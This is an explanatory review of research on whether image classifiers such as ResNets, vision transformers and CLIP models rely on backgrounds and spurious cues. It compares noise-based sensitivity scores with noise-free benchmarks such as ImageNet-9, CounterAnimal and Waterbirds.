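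Scores, and the gaps between networks' scores, also depend on which classes a dataset contains. Moayeri and colleagues computed a version of the score for single photographs, replacing accuracy with the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Among networks of similar size, the ViT responded mainly to the object in every class, while the DeiT had many negative scores in some classes. *Corner Cases* found large differences between classes without using noise. When it filled in the object with background, networks could still often name classes such as snorkel, bobsled and volleyball.

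Transformers with larger patches score lower on both datasets and under both formulas. In Singla and colleagues' results, increasing the patch size from 16 to 32 pixels lowers the average for ViT-S and ViT-B from 0.29 to 0.19, or from 0.53 to 0.43 after rescaling. CLIP ViT-B falls from 0.14 to 0.12, or from 0.42 to 0.38 after rescaling. RIVAL10 shows the same trend when scores are averaged over all seven noise strengths. Even a consistent difference in scores may not reflect a difference in reliance, however. A 224 × 224 pixel image contains only 49 of the larger patches, so more of the object shares a patch with some background, and noise meant for the background enters the same tokens as the object.

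## Whether tests without noise rank models the same way

Many of the doubts about noise scores arise because networks may differ in how they react to noise as well as in what they rely on. Researchers can check this by measuring reliance without noise and seeing whether the networks rank in the same order. Psychologists call such agreement *convergent validity*. For example, if a questionnaire and an observer's notes both measure shyness, they should rank people in roughly the same order. Agreement is more convincing when the tests differ more than RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M do.

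Three published claims rest largely on noise scores: that adversarial training makes networks rely more on backgrounds, that transformers rely on backgrounds more than convolutional networks do, and that zero-shot CLIP models are highly susceptible to spurious features.

*Spuriosity Rankings*, a later paper that shares three authors with *Core Risk Minimization*, gives reasons in its appendix for avoiding noise. According to the appendix, noisy images are unnatural and the results depend too much on the strength of the noise. It adds that some networks are trained on noisy images, so accuracy drops "cannot be reasonably compared" across diverse models. These objections were to the raw accuracy drops in the 2021 test, but the first two also apply to the relative sensitivity score.

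### Changing the background without noise

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a dataset called ImageNet-9 by grouping ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one version of the dataset, the new background comes from the object's own class, and in another it comes from a random class. The *background gap* is the difference in a model's accuracy between the two versions.

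A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies 96.2% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy falls to 82.3% when the object is pasted onto a background from the same class, and to 76.3% when the background is random. The difference between the last two figures, 6.0 points, is its background gap. The drop from the originals to the same-class backgrounds is 13.9 points, more than twice as large, even though those backgrounds still suit the class. Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, so Xiao and colleagues compare the two pasted versions with each other rather than with the originals. This comparison is fair if the edges lower accuracy equally in both versions, but they may stand out more against an unrelated background.

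Xiao and colleagues also tested networks on backgrounds alone, after covering the object with repeated strips of its surroundings. Among the five ImageNet-trained networks in the main results, those that do better on backgrounds alone tend to have smaller gaps. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite, is −0.5. Five networks are very few, but Xiao and colleagues saw a similar pattern across a larger set, where more accurate networks get more information from backgrounds and are also misled by them less. The definition of reliance used here matches only what a network loses when the background changes, not what it can learn from the background.

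*Spuriosity Rankings* avoids pasted edges by using natural photographs in which a class's spurious cue is either strong or weak. More accurate networks do better on both sets, so Wang and colleagues fit a line that predicts accuracy on the weak-cue photographs from accuracy on the strong-cue ones. A network's *effective robustness* is its distance above or below that line. If the line predicts 60% and the network reaches 65%, its effective robustness is 5 points. The test needs no noise or masks, but it depends on Salient ImageNet's labels.

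In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built the CounterAnimal dataset from animal photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each of 45 animals, they compared an "easy" background, on which a CLIP model did well, with a "hard" one, on which it did badly. The model recognises 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. In total, the dataset has 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

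Natural photographs differ in more than their backgrounds. The CLIP model recognises 87.8% of vultures against the sky but only 41.8% of those in trees. A vulture in the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and may be partly hidden by branches. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot be the only reason for CLIP models' gaps on CounterAnimal.

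Object size is another difference. *Corner Cases* measures its effect by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs, filling in the holes, and pasting the objects back at different sizes, onto either their own backgrounds or random ones. When an object covers a quarter of the image and keeps its own background, a ResNet-50 is right 72.4% of the time. Shrinking the object to a sixteenth of the image lowers accuracy to 45.8%, while changing only the background lowers it to 55.9%. So if the animals in an uncommon setting also happen to be smaller, a network could show a large accuracy gap without relying much on the setting.

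Object size and background cues are also linked across ImageNet's classes. With the objects erased, a ConvNeXt-Base in *Corner Cases* still identifies the correct class more often for classes whose objects tend to be small or off-centre, although the correlation is weak. A flaw in the study is that it moves rectangular boxes rather than outlined objects, so some of the original background moves with each object.

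### Adversarial training

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested the claim about adversarial training most directly. They compared 20 robust ResNets with two standard ones on five benchmarks, only two of which use noise. Ten of the robust networks were trained against ℓ2 attacks, which limit the total size of the change to an image, and ten against ℓ∞ attacks, which limit the change to any one pixel value. Each group of ten covers two ResNet sizes and five attack strengths.

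They also explain why the type of attack should matter. For a linear model with weights θ, an attacker with budget ε can shift the output by at most ε‖θ‖_q, where the attack uses the ℓp norm and 1/p + 1/q = 1. Suppose that a core feature and a spurious feature carry nearly the same information. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature can be shifted by ε. If it puts 0.5 on each feature instead, the largest shifts are

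ℓ2 attack: ε × √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71ε

ℓ∞ attack: ε × (0.5 + 0.5) = ε

Training against ℓ2 attacks therefore favors using the spurious feature too, because the attacker must then spread the same budget over more features. Against an ℓ∞ attack, splitting the weight between the features doesn't help unless the spurious feature varies on a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, it needs only a third of the weight to have the same effect, and the largest shift falls to (0.5 + 0.17)ε = 0.67ε.

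| Benchmark | Uses noise | After ℓ2 training | After ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL10 | Yes | Less sensitive to the object | Less sensitive to the object |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Yes | Less sensitive to core features | No such effect |
| ImageNet-9 | No | Larger background gap in 9 of 10 networks | Larger gap in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | No | Larger gap in 10 of 10 | Larger gap in 6 of 10 |
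| ObjectNet | No | Larger fall than expected (both types together) | Larger fall than expected (both types together) |

Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The researchers trained a new final layer on a set in which 95% of the birds matched their background, then measured how much accuracy fell when bird and background did not match. ObjectNet contains photographs that people took of objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

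The benchmarks agree well for ℓ2 training. On ImageNet-9, the ResNet-50 trained against the strongest ℓ2 attacks loses 18.9% of its accuracy when the background changes class, while the standard ResNet-50 loses 9.7%. The equivalent loss for the ResNet-50 in *Noise or Signal* is 7.3%, about two points below the other standard network, so variation between standard networks is unlikely to explain the nine-point difference. The gaps on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds also grow fairly steadily with the strength of the attacks used in training.

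This is better evidence than the noise scores, because accounting for clean accuracy almost removed the difference between robust and standard ResNets on Salient ImageNet-1M. Robust ResNets also have the lowest effective robustness in *Spuriosity Rankings* and do badly on Spurious ImageNet. However, a robust ResNet helped choose the cues or photographs for both of those tests, a problem that ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds do not have.

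The claim does not hold in general for ℓ∞ training. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi suggest that spurious features are effectively smaller in Salient ImageNet-1M because a small change can make a background suit one of 1,000 classes. That could explain why results on it differ from those on RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes. But ImageNet-9 has only nine classes, and the ℓ∞ networks split evenly on it.

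The ObjectNet result is harder to interpret. A chair photographed from above looks different whatever is behind it, yet Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi treat ObjectNet's changes as affecting only spurious features. Robust networks may simply be worse at recognising objects from odd angles. As a control, Moayeri and colleagues used ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as noise and blur to whole photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet-C is a roughly constant proportion of ordinary ImageNet accuracy for both robust and standard networks. This counts against the idea that robust networks are generally fragile, although noise over a whole photograph differs from noise in a region beside a clean object.

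### Transformers and convolutional networks

The claim about transformers does much less well. CounterAnimal includes 15 networks trained on ImageNet labels, of which the table gives seven.

| Network | Easy group (%) | Hard group (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 59.6 | 39.2 | 20.3 |
| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
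| ViT-L/32 (transformer) | 81.2 | 67.5 | 13.7 |
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 81.8 | 68.2 | 13.6 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

The convolutional networks have both the largest and the smallest drops, with the four transformers in between. Networks that are more accurate on the easy group have smaller drops, with a Spearman correlation of −0.97 over all 15 networks, so architecture can explain little of the variation in drops. For example, ViT-L/32, a transformer, and ResNet-101, a convolutional network, are about equally accurate and have nearly equal drops.

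ResNet-50 has a published noise score of 0.46 and ViT-B/16 scores no higher than 0.31, so by this measure ResNet-50 depends less on backgrounds. On CounterAnimal, however, ViT-B/16 is ahead by more than five points. The two studies took their networks from different libraries, so the trained weights probably differ, but a general difference between architectures should not depend on which weights are used.

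*Spuriosity Rankings* does not show a clear divide either. Wang and colleagues describe most trends as muted, except for CLIP and adversarially trained networks. The variance of the gap between photographs with strong and weak cues is 3.1 times as large across classes as across the 89 networks. The choice of classes could therefore affect the result more than the choice of network.

Xiao and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, but their results show how much training can matter. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a background gap of 6.0 points, while one trained only on photographs from the nine broad classes has a gap of 14.3. Training on the same photographs sorted into 144 classes instead of nine reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, although Xiao and colleagues had suspected that finer classes force a network to focus more on the object. They found that adding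 more photographs hardly reduced the gap, and they do not explain the rest of the difference.

*Corner Cases* offers some support for the claim. The table shows how much accuracy each of its five networks loses when a centred object moves from its own background to a random one.

| Network | Loss, small object (points) | Loss, large object (points) | Share of accuracy lost, small object | Share of accuracy lost, large object |
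|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base (convolutional) | 39.5 | 12.4 | 66% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 34.0 | 16.6 | 74% | 23% |
| MViTv2 (transformer) | 36.0 | 22.5 | 87% | 32% |
| CoAtNet (mixed) | 35.5 | 27.3 | 87% | 37% |
| Hiera (transformer) | 44.8 | 26.8 | 91% | 36% |

Small objects cover a sixteenth of the image and large ones a quarter. When the networks are ranked by the percentage points of accuracy they lose, the rankings at the two sizes are unrelated, with a Spearman correlation of 0. ConvNeXt-Base, for example, loses the least with large objects and the second most with small ones. When the loss is measured as a share of the original accuracy, the two rankings nearly match, with a correlation of 0.9. The results differ because most of the networks recognise very few small objects on random backgrounds, so a network that started with lower accuracy has fewer points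 to lose.

Both convolutional networks lose a smaller share of their accuracy than the other three models at these two sizes. At the size in between, though, ResNet-50 loses 62%, more than MViTv2 or CoAtNet. ConvNeXt-Base was also trained on a larger version of ImageNet than the others. These results are too limited to support a general claim about architecture.

The same study provides some evidence for Singla and colleagues' suspicion about heavy augmentation. *Corner Cases* compares a ResNet-50 trained without augmentation with one trained using a modern recipe that mixes, cuts and erases parts of images. With large objects, the background lowers accuracy by 19.3 points for the plain network and 27.8 for the augmented one. A ViT-Base that began as a CLIP model falls between them at 24.9. For the two smaller object sizes, however, the augmented network loses no larger share of its accuracy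 than the plain one, so augmentation may matter only when the object is easy to see.

One finding about transformers from the noise tests also holds on CounterAnimal. Networks with 32-pixel patches do worse than those with 16-pixel patches, by 5.5 points for ViT-B and 2.6 for ViT-L. CLIP ViT-B shows the same pattern with all four training sets that allow the comparison. The photographs have no added noise, so stray noise in the object's tokens cannot be the reason. But the networks with larger patches are also less accurate, which may be enough to explain their larger drops.

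### Zero-shot CLIP models

CLIP models had the lowest noise scores and, in *Spuriosity Rankings*, the highest effective robustness. (One sentence in the introduction describes CLIP models as the most biased, but the results and appendix show the opposite.) Much of the advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues trained a final layer on CLIP's features using ImageNet labels.

*From What to How* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It measures how well models separate real photographs of a class from misleading ones, and includes 50 of the cues that Neuhaus and colleagues found. CLIP models did better than linear classifiers on spurious cues, but they did much worse when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when the image contained misleading text.

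CounterAnimal gives the opposite result. Accuracy drops by 9.4 to 30.2 points for CLIP models and by 7.7 to 20.3 points for networks trained on ImageNet labels. CLIP models are often less accurate to begin with, so the table pairs models with similar accuracy on the easy group. The names in brackets are the captioned-image datasets that the CLIP models trained on.

| ImageNet-trained network | Easy group (%) | Drop (points) | CLIP model | Easy group (%) | Drop (points) |
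|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 79.8 | 15.5 | ViT-B/16 (DataComp) | 80.4 | 16.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 81.8 | 13.6 | ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | 82.2 | 16.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.0 | 10.0 | ViT-B/16 (DFN) | 85.0 | 14.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 89.1 | 7.7 | ViT-L/14 (DataComp) | 89.3 | 9.4 |

The CLIP model has the larger drop in every pair, but only by 0.6 to 4.4 points, and the way Wang, Lin and colleagues chose the photographs could account for that difference. They kept an animal only if the accuracy of one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, changed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. They then used the backgrounds on which that model was most and least accurate. As one would expect, that model has the largest drop in the study, 30.2 points, and other CLIP models probably share some of its weaknesses.

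*Spuriosity Rankings* has the opposite bias because its cues come from a network trained on ImageNet. CLIP learned from different images and may have picked up different cues. In both studies, the type of model that did not supply the cues looks more robust. This is another instance of the annotation problem, so a general claim about CLIP's susceptibility is incomplete unless it specifies the cues.

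Wang, Lin and colleagues designed CounterAnimal to test for cues that CLIP learns from its own training data. They found smaller accuracy drops in larger CLIP models and in those trained on carefully filtered images, but training on more images alone did not reduce the drop.

They also planted a cue to test whether CLIP's training method explains the conflicting rankings. Each of nine image classes had its own background colour in 80% of the training images, and the colours changed in the test. Fine-tuning CLIP with its usual image-and-text objective gave no real advantage over ordinary training on labels. Training with text did not make CLIP clearly worse either, so the result does not support Singla and colleagues' conjecture about text. Differences in training data seem a more likely reason.

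CLIP responds to backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognises 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. The noise tests correctly showed that CLIP uses such cues, but the noise-free tests do not confirm that it uses them more than other models do.

### Edited photographs and current models

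Later benchmarks are designed to avoid both pasted edges and uncontrolled differences between photographs. Agarwal and colleagues used a generative image-editing model to place 33 ImageNet classes on the same set of backgrounds, including water, snow, forest, desert and indoor scenes. In their check, people rated how well the edits preserved the main object at 4.86 out of 5. Every class appears on every background, so the snow images include animals that don't live in snow. But the benchmark is for CLIP models, so it cannot show how they compare with other classifiers.

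Researchers also still use ImageNet-9. *Inference Dynamics* compares pairs of its images that differ only in the background, with the same object at the same size and position. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) finds that recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related in meaning to the object. If so, the size of a background gap depends partly on which backgrounds a researcher chooses. As a control, the study also shows objects on plain black, plain white and a smooth random pattern whose mix of coarse and fine detail resembles that of natural images. Comparing the three helps show whether a result depends on the filler.

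Current vision-language models answer questions about an image in words. CounterAnimal tests two early models of this kind, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, and reports drops of 8.3 and 10.0 points. These drops are small compared with CLIP's, but the comparison is unreliable. The two models chose among only 20 class names, while the CLIP figures printed beside theirs are identical to those from the test with 1,000 names.

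Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, tested convergent validity directly on open vision-language models. They erased an object from a photograph, such as a remote control, and left other objects that usually appear with it, such as a television. They then asked whether the photograph contained a remote control. A model that relies on context tends to say yes. To separate this from a general tendency to say yes, or from confusion caused by the edit, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image and subtracted the error rate:

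context reliance = error on the erased object − error on the unrelated object

This measure correlated with how often models reported absent objects in unedited photographs. The Spearman correlation was 0.78 across 18 models on one set of photographs and 0.59 across 30 models on another. A test that uses edited images and has a matched control can therefore rank models in much the same way as one that uses natural images.

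The agreement is less secure on the second set. A model's general tendency to say yes predicts its errors there better (a correlation of 0.70) than context reliance does (0.59). With that tendency held fixed, the correlation between context reliance and errors falls to 0.47, and among nine models that were not used to design the measure it disappears (−0.03). On the first set, the correlation hardly changes with the same adjustment (0.77).

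These models do not include the older ResNets or zero-shot CLIP classifiers, so the study cannot confirm or overturn the 2022 rankings. It does show that a model's reliance on one cue may be a poor guide to its reliance on another, so a model that ranks well for ignoring an object's surroundings may still be easy to mislead with text. Mohammad and Younis also pasted sentences onto photographs, each denying that a visible object was present, and measured how often each model's answers agreed with the text. The correlation between reliance on text and reliance on context was −0.34, with a confidence interval from −0.76 to 0.20.
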